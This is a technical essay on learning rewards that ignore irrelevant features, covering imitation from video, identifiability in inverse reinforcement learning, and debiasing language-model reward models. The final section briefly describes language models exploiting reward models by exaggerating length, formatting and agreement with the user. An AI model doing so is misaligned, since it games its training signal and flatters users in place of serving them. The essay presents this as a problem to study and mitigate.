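| Limit on domain information | Reaching | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 bits | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 bits | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 bits | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 bits | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 bits | 0.58 | 0.63 |

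The version with no limits also lacked the videos of random behaviour, so the top row differs from the others in more than one way. Each figure averages five runs, with standard errors as large as 0.35, so the differences among the middle rows mean little. The clearest result is that the reaching score falls at 0.01 bits, which fits the argument that near-complete independence removes useful information.

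In a harder task, where a simulated arm strikes a ball into a target, DisentanGAIL scored 0.92. Replacing its limits with domain confusion reduced the score to 0.55, barely above the 0.50 it scored with no limits.

### How much full invariance costs

Let Y be the label (expert or non-expert), A the background and Z the features. The entropy H(A) measures uncertainty about the background in bits, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, start from the inequality

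H(A | Z) ≤ H(A | Y) + H(Y | Z)

In words, someone who knows the features can try to infer the label and then use the label to guess the background.

Full invariance, meaning statistical independence, requires H(A | Z) = H(A). If the images determine the labels without error, the best accuracy requires H(Y | Z) = 0. Substituting both into the inequality gives H(A) ≤ H(A | Y), which holds only if the label provides no information about the background. When the two are dependent, full invariance and perfect accuracy are incompatible. Akuzawa and colleagues prove that the conflict still occurs when the labels contain some unavoidable error, as long as the information shared by background and label exceeds H(Y | X), where X is the original image.

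They also find the maximum invariance possible without losing accuracy. With error-free labels, it is H(A | Z) = H(A | Y), so the features Z have to reveal at least as much about the background A as the label Y does.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the loss exactly when the label and the background each have two possible values. The most information that fully invariant features can keep about the label is

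H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

where Δ is the difference between the probability of an expert label in one background and in the other.

Suppose a dataset has 450 expert and 50 non-expert videos filmed in a kitchen, and 50 expert and 450 non-expert videos filmed in a laboratory. The label (expert or non-expert) and the room each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the share of expert videos differs between the rooms by Δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Fully invariant features can therefore keep at most 0.2 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the label.

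The following assignment of three codes achieves this maximum.

| Videos | "Expert" | "Non-expert" | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, expert (450) | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| Kitchen, non-expert (50) | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Laboratory, expert (50) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory, non-expert (450) | 0 | 50 | 400 |

Each room has 50 "expert", 50 "non-expert" and 400 "unclear" codes, so the code does not reveal the room. The code identifies the labels of 200 videos with certainty. The other 800 are half expert and half non-expert, so guesses about them are right half the time. Overall accuracy is 60%, the highest possible for any prediction that is independent of the room.

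Assigning these codes requires knowing the room, because an expert video always gets the "expert" code in the laboratory but usually gets "unclear" in the kitchen. So the code fails the earlier test φ(x, b) = φ(x, b′), even though it is statistically independent of the background. A feature that records only skill passes that test and predicts every label correctly, but an observer can use it to guess the room with 90% accuracy.

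The codes still provide a usable reward. Suppose "expert" earns 1, "unclear" earns 0.5 and "non-expert" earns 0. In either room, expert behaviour then earns about 0.56 more on average than non-expert behaviour, compared with 1 more under a reward for skill alone. The signal is therefore weaker, and it is also noisier. In practice, adversarial training may not find features as good as these.

The same formulas show how the cost grows with the correlation, when both labels and both rooms are equally common.

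| Room matches label | Label information kept with full invariance | Best accuracy with full invariance | Room information kept with perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.5 bits | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.2 bits | 60% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 50% | 1 bit |

The bottom row shows the original kitchen-and-laboratory problem. With the 100 novice videos from the kitchen and the extra 100 learner videos from the laboratory added, fully invariant features can keep at most 0.31 bits of information about the label, up from 0. That is still well below the 0.81 bits needed to identify every label in the enlarged dataset, where a quarter of the videos are expert.

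### Invariance within each class

The conflict disappears if the features only have to be independent of the background within each class. Features of expert videos should then have the same distribution in the kitchen as in the laboratory, and so should features of non-expert videos. A feature that records only skill meets this requirement and predicts every label correctly. In the 90% example it still carries 0.53 bits of information about the room, only because skill and room are correlated.

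Akuzawa and colleagues use a related idea in their method, AFLAC. Domain confusion trains the features to fool the domain classifier, whereas AFLAC trains them so that the classifier gives each domain the probability implied by the label alone. In the example, the classifier should give an expert video a 90% chance of being in the kitchen.

AFLAC was tested on classification tasks that included recognising images in different artistic styles and emotions in speech. Each test used a domain absent from training. For speech, average accuracy was 62.4% for an ordinary network, 60.3% for one trained with domain confusion and 64.0% for AFLAC. The differences were much larger for one male speaker, for whom the accuracies were 76.6%, 47.2% and 74.3% respectively. For the images, the averages were within one percentage point of each other.

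With the right weight, the methods that aim for full invariance sometimes beat AFLAC. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern accuracy on data with the same correlation as the training data. The correlation may differ in a new domain, and giving up accuracy on familiar domains can then improve accuracy on the new one.

Learning invariance within each class requires examples of that class from more than one background. If every expert video comes from the kitchen and every non-expert video from the laboratory, neither class has different backgrounds to compare, so a feature that records only the room meets the invariance requirement.

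Imitation across domains usually has this gap for the expert class, because the expert never appears in the learner's domain. Novice videos and recordings of random behaviour cover only unskilled behaviour. Training on them can make the features ignore the colour of the table, which is visible in every video, but it may not help with a difference that appears only during success, such as how a human hand and a robot gripper look when they close correctly around an object.

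### Balancing the data

A designer could also remove the correlation from the data. In the 90% example, this could mean keeping 50 videos of each combination of room and label. Half of the videos in each room would then be expert, so Δ would be 0 and full invariance would not reduce accuracy. Because the room would no longer predict the label, even an ordinary discriminator would be less likely to use it.

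Balancing the data this way discards 800 of the 1,000 videos. Giving each of the 100 mismatched videos nine times the weight of the others achieves the same balance and keeps all 1,000. But by the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted videos. Neither approach works when the room matches the label in every video, because two of the four combinations of room and label are missing.

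Designers can use a simulator to produce the missing combinations of background and behaviour, as Żołna and colleagues did when they started the learner's episodes from the demonstrators' block positions. With a real robot, designers may have to record the novice in the kitchen or the expert in the laboratory.

### Recent work on rewards from video

Recent methods still use several of these ideas. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the features of individual frames hard to assign to a domain before combining them into sequences. It also trains decoders to reconstruct the original images from the features, which discourages the encoder from discarding task details. The domain comparison includes random behaviour from both domains. One example transfers fast forward movement from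 a simulated two-legged walker to a cheetah-like body.

Other work translates between domains instead of hiding their differences. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) describes visual mismatch as a difference in how states produce images, so the same situation can look different to the expert and the learner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) train a model that maps the learner's images into the expert's domain, then reward behaviour that is likely under the model. They report that this gives meaningful rewards for images of a real robot when all the expert videos are simulated. Translation still has the same underlying problem, because the model has to treat some differences as appearance and others as behaviour.

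*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to help make that distinction. The model compares preferred and rejected behaviour to infer what the demonstrator intended, and the system then matches new situations to training situations that are equivalent for that intention. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching by visual or semantic similarity. Like the novice videos, the rejected examples show what a good demonstration has that a bad one lacks.

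Large pretrained models may also make rewards less dependent on one scene. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared rewards along a successful trajectory in a new scene. A reward from a model trained on large amounts of data to predict the environment still worked, but a reward module not trained on that scene gave meaningless values. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as general reward functions on successful and failed attempts across many tasks and robot bodies. The failed attempts matter because a model tested only on successes could score well just by recognising the task.

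Elapsed time, like scenery, can make a reward inaccurate, because later frames in successful demonstrations usually show more progress. Kim and colleagues use this correlation deliberately, training a discriminator with a target of 0.75 for an expert frame halfway through an episode, 1 for the last frame and 0 for any non-expert frame. But a robot that drops a block late in an episode loses progress, while a reward that tracks elapsed time would still rise.

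*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos, labelled with the task conditions that held at each moment. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but scores given during an attempt tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than the actual state of the task. The model from *RoboReward* was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks. Some training methods in the survey reverse or repeat frames and adjust the progress labels to match. This weakens the correlation between time and progress, much as balanced data weakens the correlation between room and skill.

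The benchmark also included videos in which the camera did not show whether the task had succeeded. None of the 27 evaluators indicated that the outcome was not visible.

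## Can demonstrations show which features the reward really ignores?

In the video examples, designers decided what counted as background. A designer who is unsure might hope to learn this from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, so that an agent can pursue the same goals in places the expert never went. If the inferred reward doesn't depend on a feature, the designer can presumably ignore that feature.

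Behaviour can mislead in both directions, though. The sailor's course depends on the wind even though the reward for reaching the harbour does not. Someone who loves sunshine may act exactly like someone who is indifferent to it, because neither can change the weather.

### What one expert leaves open

If the expert always takes the best action, almost any reward could explain the demonstrations. A constant reward fits every policy, because it makes all actions equally good. A reward that is positive for whatever the expert does and zero otherwise also fits.

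Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get further by studying experts whose choices are slightly random. Such an expert maximises the discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy of each choice, so a larger λ makes the choices more random. The resulting policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

where V(s) is the highest value available from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another.

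If the traffic light is equally likely to be red or green and crossing has no lasting effects, a driver whose reward is 1 for obeying and 0 for disobeying, with λ = 0.5, will obey on 88% of steps. An observer who knows λ can recover the difference in reward from the odds of obeying, since 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) is about 1.

Cao and colleagues' first theorem describes every reward that fits a given policy. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π the expert's policy and v its value function:

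R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

The formula comes from writing Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then solving for the reward. The harder part of the proof is showing that every v works, which is done by showing that the value function of the resulting reward can be neither above nor below v in any state.

The policy contains no information about v, so v can take any value in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries, and the policy gives only 300 independent constraints on them. The terms in v are a form of potential shaping, with potential −v, averaged over the next state.

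As explained earlier, shaping cannot remove the reward's dependence on this traffic light's colour, so a single expert is enough to show that the light matters.

The same observer would be stuck if crossing on red damaged the car. Suppose that it always does, that x records the damage at the next step, and that γ = 0.9. Here are two possible rewards for the driver:

- **The damage reward** is 1 for each crossing, on either colour, and −5 for each step on which x records damage. It ignores the light.
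- **The red-light reward** is 1 for each crossing, with 4.5 subtracted if the light is red. It ignores the damage.

A penalty of 5 one step later is equivalent to a penalty of 4.5 now, so both rewards lead to the same policy. The driver goes at 88% of green lights and at fewer than 0.1% of red lights. The observer cannot tell whether the driver's reward ignores the light, however long they watch this driver in this car.

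An algorithm will still return one of the candidate rewards, and its conventions determine which. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods in effect treat v as constant, as if the expert cared only about immediate reward. In this example, treating v as constant gives the red-light reward, up to a term that depends only on the colour, even if the driver cares only about the car.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

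Suppose the driver has a sturdier car, and crossing on red causes damage only 10% of the time. Under the damage reward, the expected penalty falls to 0.45, so crossing gains 0.55 and the driver crosses on 75% of reds. Under the red-light reward, the driver still crosses on fewer than 0.1%.

Suppose the observer sees 75%. Write p for the immediate penalty for crossing on red and d for the penalty for a step with damage. The two cars give two equations:

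p + 0.9 d = 4.5

p + 0.09 d = 0.45

The only solution is d = 5 and p = 0. So if the reward consists only of these penalties and the bonus for crossing, the demonstrations now show that it ignores the light.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. Two experts with the same reward act in environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for compatible rewards applies to both, so for every state and action

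λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′) | s, a] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′) | s, a]

The only unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine v₁ or v₂ up to a constant, the equations also determine the reward up to a constant. Nobody can recover that constant from behaviour, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choices.

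Demonstrations from agents with different discount factors can expose a change in reward that one agent's behaviour would not reveal, as an example adapted from Skalse and Abate shows. A traveller can go straight from A to C or stop at B on the way. Suppose the reward for going from A to B rises by 90 and the reward for going on to C falls by 100. For a traveller with discount factor γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. For one with γ = 0.8, stopping at B becomes more attractive by 10.

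Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns. The test computes the rank of their coefficient matrix, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

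In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, observing experts under two levels of random movement was enough, as was observing experts with two discount factors under the same level.

Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate from limited data. If the second car suffered damage on 99% of red crossings instead of 10%, the coefficients of d would be 0.9 and 0.891. An error of 0.05 in one measured total would then shift the estimate of d by more than 5, as much as the penalty. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of the test, which requires a larger margin when the possible error is larger.

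### A background term that no expert can reveal

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts an observer watches. This happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable that evolves on its own, because adding a function of that variable to the reward never changes behaviour.

Suppose drivers also enjoy green lights, so their reward includes a bonus of 2 for every step when the light is green. As long as the lights change on their own, no driver's behaviour would reveal this bonus, whatever car they drove. Leaving the bonus out of the reward is harmless in that case, but it would matter for an agent that could switch the lights.

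So demonstrations can reveal how a reward depends jointly on an exogenous feature and the action, as they did at the traffic light, but they cannot show that the reward ignores the feature completely.

A model of company investment shows how extra assumptions fill this gap. The company has 400 possible states, made up of 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity. Managers choose how much to invest, while productivity changes on its own. Rolland and colleagues observed optimal managers under two levels of random variation in productivity. Identification required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552.

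They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. This left 803 unknowns: 400 values for each of the two experts, plus 3 weights. The rank was also 803, so the data identified the weights exactly as 1, 1 and −1. A constant could no longer be added to the reward, because no combination of these features gives the same reward everywhere.

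Productivity still affects this reward, because sales depend on it. The list of features rules out only a separate term for productivity, and behaviour cannot reveal whether such a term exists. The researchers assumed there was none when they chose the features; they did not learn this from the demonstrations.

### Rewards that ignore the action

Another common assumption is that the reward depends on the state alone. Fu, Luo and Levine used it in 2018 in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of the imitation method in which a discriminator's output serves as the reward. AIRL builds the discriminator's score from two learned functions:

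g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h can absorb potential shaping, which leaves g as a reward to reuse in other environments.

Whether g is the true reward depends on two conditions, which Cao and colleagues work out for slightly random experts. The first is that some state-only reward fits the policy at all. The formula for compatible rewards must then give the same result for every action, so for any action a and a fixed reference action a₀,

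λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

A state-only reward can favour an action only because of where that action leads. At the traffic light with no lasting effects, going and waiting lead to the same future, so the right-hand side is zero. The only policy that fits a state-only reward in this case is to go or wait with equal probability, so a driver who obeys the light violates the condition.

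The second condition is that only one such reward fits, apart from the constant. Suppose days and nights alternate whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward on every day and subtracting 10 on every night leaves behaviour unchanged, because each day's gain cancels the next night's discounted loss (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some earlier state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When each action has only one possible outcome, a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for random outcomes if the actions are varied enough. The example fails this condition because no state can lead to both a day and a night in one step.

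Fu and colleagues had given a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues argue that it did not specify what the actions had to be like and was too weak on some readings. For example, an agent with only one available action behaves the same way whatever the reward, even if all states are linked.

Rolland and colleagues noticed that the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one expert is the same as for recovering an unrestricted reward from two experts who have different discount factors and act in the same environment. Assuming that the reward ignores the action can therefore replace a second expert, provided the assumption is true.

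### Assuming that the reward ignores the background

Assuming that the reward ignores the background helps in the same way. In the earlier example, crossing on red always damages the car. There are four states (red or green, damaged or not) and two actions. Without further assumptions, one driver's demonstrations leave four numbers in the reward undetermined.

If we now assume that the reward ignores the colour, we can identify everything but the constant from one driver in one car, where previously we needed a second car. On green, crossing has no later effects, so the driver's odds show that crossing itself is worth 1. On red, the odds show that crossing changes the driver's total by −3.5. The colour cannot account for the difference of 4.5, so it must come from the damage one step later, whose penalty is 4.5/0.9 = 5.

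But suppose the driver's true reward is the red-light reward. The observer sees the same behaviour and makes the same assumption, so again infers a penalty of 5 for damage. This precise estimate fits the data perfectly but is wrong. An agent trained on it would run 75% of red lights in the sturdier car, while the driver would run fewer than 0.1%. Without the assumption, the analysis would at least have shown that both explanations were possible.

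In some environments, data can refute a false assumption of invariance. When crossing has no lasting effects, a reward that ignores the colour predicts the same behaviour on red as on green, and an observer who records the colour will see that the prediction is wrong.

Designers lose this check if they also remove the colour from the data. Suppose that they record only whether the driver goes or waits, and fit a maximum-entropy reward with a value u for going and w for waiting. The fit chooses values for which the model goes as often as the expert does:

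u − w = λ log(share of steps going / share of steps waiting)

The driver who obeys on 88% of steps goes on half of all steps, because red and green are equally likely. The right-hand side is therefore λ log 1 = 0, and the fitted rewards for going and waiting are equal. An agent trained on this reward with the same entropy bonus goes or waits with equal probability, so it obeys the light half the time. Collecting more demonstrations only makes the estimate of a zero difference between the rewards more precise.

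If the light is green 80% of the time, the expert goes on 73% of steps. The fitted agent goes equally often, but at the same rate whatever the colour, so it obeys the light on 64% of steps, compared with 88% for the expert.

Anyone who still has a record of the light's colours can detect the problem by comparing how well models with and without the colour predict the driver's actions. When both colours are equally likely, the uncertainty about each action is 1 bit without the colour and about 0.53 bits with it. This comparison shows that the driver responds to the light, but not whether the reward depends on it, as the two explanations for the damaged car illustrate.

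### Looking for what several experts have in common

The designer could instead use variation among experts to decide what to ignore. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) observe in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that pooling demonstrations mixes the experts' shared goal with their individual habits. If most drivers in a dataset come from a town where people keep to the left lane, a reward learned from it may favour that lane.

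Their method keeps each expert's data separate and adds a training penalty adapted from invariant risk minimisation. In the simplest version, each expert's penalty is the squared distance between the average features in that expert's demonstrations and the average features the model predicts. Training adjusts the features themselves to reduce this penalty, which discourages features that fit some experts well and others badly.

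The method relies on all the experts performing the same task nearly optimally and differing only in incidental ways. It can then discard a preference for the left lane if some drivers prefer the right. If everyone keeps left, the data doesn't show that the lane is incidental. And if some of the drivers are ambulance crews who drive through red lights, the penalty may discourage the model from using the traffic light, even though the other drivers should obey it.

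Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the penalty on a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner. Some routes had far more demonstrations than others. Ordinary maximum-entropy learning overfitted to the demonstrated routes. The reward learned with the penalty was much less tied to any one group, so it should be easier to reuse if an obstacle blocks a route.

They then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, changed the robots' physical properties, and trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The table shows the new policies' scores under the true reward after a change in body mass, using rewards learned with AIRL. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that stops the reward from changing too sharply.

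| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across these robots and two other learning methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some leads are small compared with the variation between runs, and for three of the robots in the table, the smoothness penalty alone provides most of the improvement.

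The researchers also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they call this need for tuning the method's main limitation. Someone trying to learn an unknown reward has no true score to tune against. The robot experiments are an easy test of the assumptions, because the researchers created the variety by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies, not by using demonstrators with conflicting preferences.

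### What other kinds of data leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues list the ambiguities about the reward that remain after unlimited data of various kinds. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. In a given environment, only the reward's average over next states affects returns, so rewards with the same average fit the data equally well.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
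|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a slightly random expert | Potential shaping; how the reward is spread over next states |
| Exact returns of complete sequences of behaviour | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start; steps that can never be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; steps that can never be reached |
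| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the reward for impossible steps |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative because one of the fragments can be a single step and the other can be empty. If a person prefers the step with probability P, and a known number β describes how consistently they choose the better option, the reward for that step is

(1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

This could distinguish the two explanations for the driver in the damaged car. The clip could end just after the car crosses on red, before x records any damage. The step earns 1 under the damage reward, so with β = 1 people would prefer the clip to an empty one 73% of the time. Under the red-light reward the step earns −3.5, and they would prefer the clip only 3% of the time.

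The calculation depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. If they made no mistakes, their choices would show which fragment is better but would not directly measure how much better. People would also have to judge the crossing without thinking about the damage that comes right after it.

### Why guarantees can fail in a new environment

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one diagonally up-right or the one diagonally down-right. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of these squares, while another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they fit the same behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always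 lands directly to the right, where the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose transition probabilities change. The learned reward's average for that action in the new environment can be any number. Skalse and Abate add that even a slight change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can make the learned reward as far from the true one as their distance measure allows. In the traveller example, a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8 produces the same error of 10 if the reward added and subtracted is ten times larger.

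These negative results are compatible with Cao and colleagues' theorem because they are about learning from one environment, while the theorem requires two that differ enough. When that condition is met, the reward is known up to a constant and can be used in any environment. In the traveller example, an observer who has watched only the patient traveller cannot predict the impatient one, but can rule out the altered reward after watching both. Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments to reduce ambiguity.

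Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward does not depend on the next state. As Skalse and colleagues note, this removes the ambiguity in the slippery grid, but it is another invariance assumption and carries the same risk. Without this assumption, each environment determines at most one weighted average of the rewards for the three landing squares, so an observer would need at least three different patterns of slipping to work out all three rewards.

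Transfer from one environment can fail even if the reward ignores the next state. Skalse and Abate note that the average of a shaping term over next states depends only on the current state and action, so shaping with any potential is still possible. This again leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues found. The damage reward and the red-light reward differ by such an average, and lead to opposite behaviour at red lights in the sturdier car.

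Behaving optimally in a particular new environment may not require identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two experts also produces optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They give another rank test for this condition, which the investment model passed for a third environment where productivity varied much more, although the reward was not identifiable.

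Another experiment used a grid with wind, which pushed the agent one extra square in a random direction. The reward was never identifiable because the wind was exogenous. But after demonstrations from four experts in environments with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the learned reward gave the right policy under a new pattern.

### Choosing environments that complement each other

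If one environment is not enough, someone has to decide which others to use. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who selects both the environments and the feedback. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s, a). In the limit of a perfectly rational person, each piece of feedback says that one sequence of behaviour is at least as good as another, which gives a constraint

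w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0

Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the discounted feature totals of the better and the worse sequence. Each constraint excludes some of the possible weights.

Demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when there were only five pieces of feedback of one type, because one demonstration implies that the expert's choices were better than many alternatives. Comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited, because they can cover pairs of sequences that no expert would produce.

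Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. The car that is always damaged by crossing on red is an example. Each red crossing is followed by one step of damage, so in any complete sequence that starts undamaged, the discounted damage total is 0.9 times the total for red crossings. All feedback about complete sequences therefore depends on the crossing penalty p and the damage penalty d only through p + 0.9d, and the teacher cannot separate the two penalties without another car. The fragments in Skalse and colleagues' analysis avoid this problem only because a fragment can end before the damage appears.

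Larian and colleagues' algorithm first selects environments that provide constraints the others don't, then inexpensive feedback within them. With the same budget, it led to much better behaviour in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

The teacher can only provide information about features on the list. Suppose the list counts crossings but leaves out the colour of the light. The teacher compares two clips that are identical except that the driver crosses on green in one and on red in the other, and prefers the green one. The feature totals are equal, so the constraint becomes w · 0 ≥ 0. Every set of weights satisfies it, so the teacher's preference has no effect on the learned reward.

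## What do language reward models lose when they are made to ignore length and style?

Rewards for language models also usually come from comparisons like the teacher's. People, or other language models, read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, and a language model then trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. Reward models also learn to favour surface features of the chosen answers, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user, and the language model learns to exaggerate them. Developers therefore try to make reward models ignore these features, sometimes losing qualities they wanted to keep.

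### What comparisons can identify

Write q for the prompt and y for an answer. In the model that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)]))

Training adjusts the reward r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people choose the first 73% of the time.

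The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so any term c(q) that depends only on the prompt cancels. Adding c(q) = 10 changes the rewards from 2 and 1 to 12 and 11, but the prediction is still 73%. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot identify c(q), however many there are, and ranking those answers does not require it. In the four-part decomposition used earlier, the prompt is the background, the answer is the action and c(q) is a background term. Leaving it out is harmless as long as the language model does not influence which prompts it receives.

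The missing term matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts. For example, a filter that keeps every answer with a reward above 5 might keep a bad answer to one prompt and reject a good answer to another.

Length and style can differ between the two answers being compared, so they do not cancel. Suppose the reward is the quality of the answer plus 0.01 per word. If one of two equally good answers is 100 words longer, people would choose it 73% of the time. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong correlation between length and reward. The percentages don't show how much of the tendency is bias, because longer answers may also contain more useful information.

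The right length also depends on the prompt. One word is enough to name the capital of Peru but not to explain how vaccines work, so no fixed bonus or penalty per word suits both prompts.

### Removing whatever depends on a marker

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which an encoder provably removes the spurious part of a text and nothing else. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, which is a prompt and an answer. A marker M records the unwanted attribute, such as the answer's length or the presence of a stock phrase. The factors that depend on M form the background b, and x is the largest set of factors independent of M.

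Their Theorem 1 concludes that the learned features are an invertible transformation of x, so they contain all the information in x and are unaffected by b. In plain words, the theorem and its proof assume that:

- The text fully determines the hidden factors.
- Every combination of factor values is possible at every value of the marker.
- The learned model reproduces the distribution of texts and markers exactly, and its encoder is continuous.
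- The model has the right number of kept features, and they are independent of M.
- Any event that depends on the background has different probabilities for at least two values of M.

The proof is by contradiction. If the kept features depended on b, there would be some range of values for which b partly determined whether a text's features fell inside it. By the last assumption, the probability of falling inside that range would then change with the marker. But the kept features are independent of the marker, so they must depend on x alone. Because the whole encoding is invertible, they preserve all of x.

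The last assumption is much stronger than it looks, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose x is a correctness score distributed symmetrically around zero, b is the answer's length relative to the median, and the two are independent. The event "x and b have the same sign" depends on b, but its probability is one half for every value of b, so the assumption fails.

This failure can be costly. An encoder could output x for long answers and −x for short ones. Its output would be independent of length, and a decoder that also received the length could still reconstruct the text. But a reward model that received only this output could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. (This encoder jumps at the median length, which the proof excludes. With two independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance, an encoder can do the same thing smoothly by rotating them through an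 angle that depends on length.)

Training may not find such encoders in practice. Ng and colleagues measured how well the learned features and the true factors predicted each other on artificial data with two marker values. The average R² was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

### Useful qualities that vary with length

Even if the last assumption held, the theorem would protect only factors that are independent of the marker. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so if the marker is length, thoroughness depends on it. Thoroughness then counts as background under the definition, and the encoder should remove it.

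Ng and colleagues call the kept features counterfactually invariant, meaning they would stay the same if someone changed the marker. Thoroughness has this property, since padding an answer with filler doesn't make it more thorough. But thoroughness is still not independent of length, just as skill was not independent of the room in the imitation videos.

A similar conflict occurs in one of the paper's tests, which used questions where the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was right, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the correct answers. When it was wrong, they added the phrase to 20% of the wrong answers. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the phrase appears in 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Correctness therefore depends statistically on the phrase, so the theorem would count correctness as background if the phrase is the marker.

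The method still helped. The researchers varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data and recorded each model's worst accuracy, which was 63% for their method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for a model with a different invariance penalty. Independence is only one term in the training objective, so training may preserve much of the information about correctness. The researchers did not test length.

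A designer can avoid the conflict by choosing a marker unrelated to quality. Suppose a language model makes a random half of the answers wordier without changing their content, and the marker records only which answers the model rewrote. Thorough answers are still longer on average, but thoroughness is independent of this marker, so it now belongs to x.

### Looking for what annotators share

Sometimes nobody can name the unwanted attribute in advance. Theorem 2 of Ng and colleagues replaces the marker with several annotators, each of whom cares about some of the hidden factors. If one annotator's ratings depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. The theorem gives conditions for recovering the shared factors, up to an invertible transformation:

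- Each annotator's rating is a weighted sum of factors plus independent noise.
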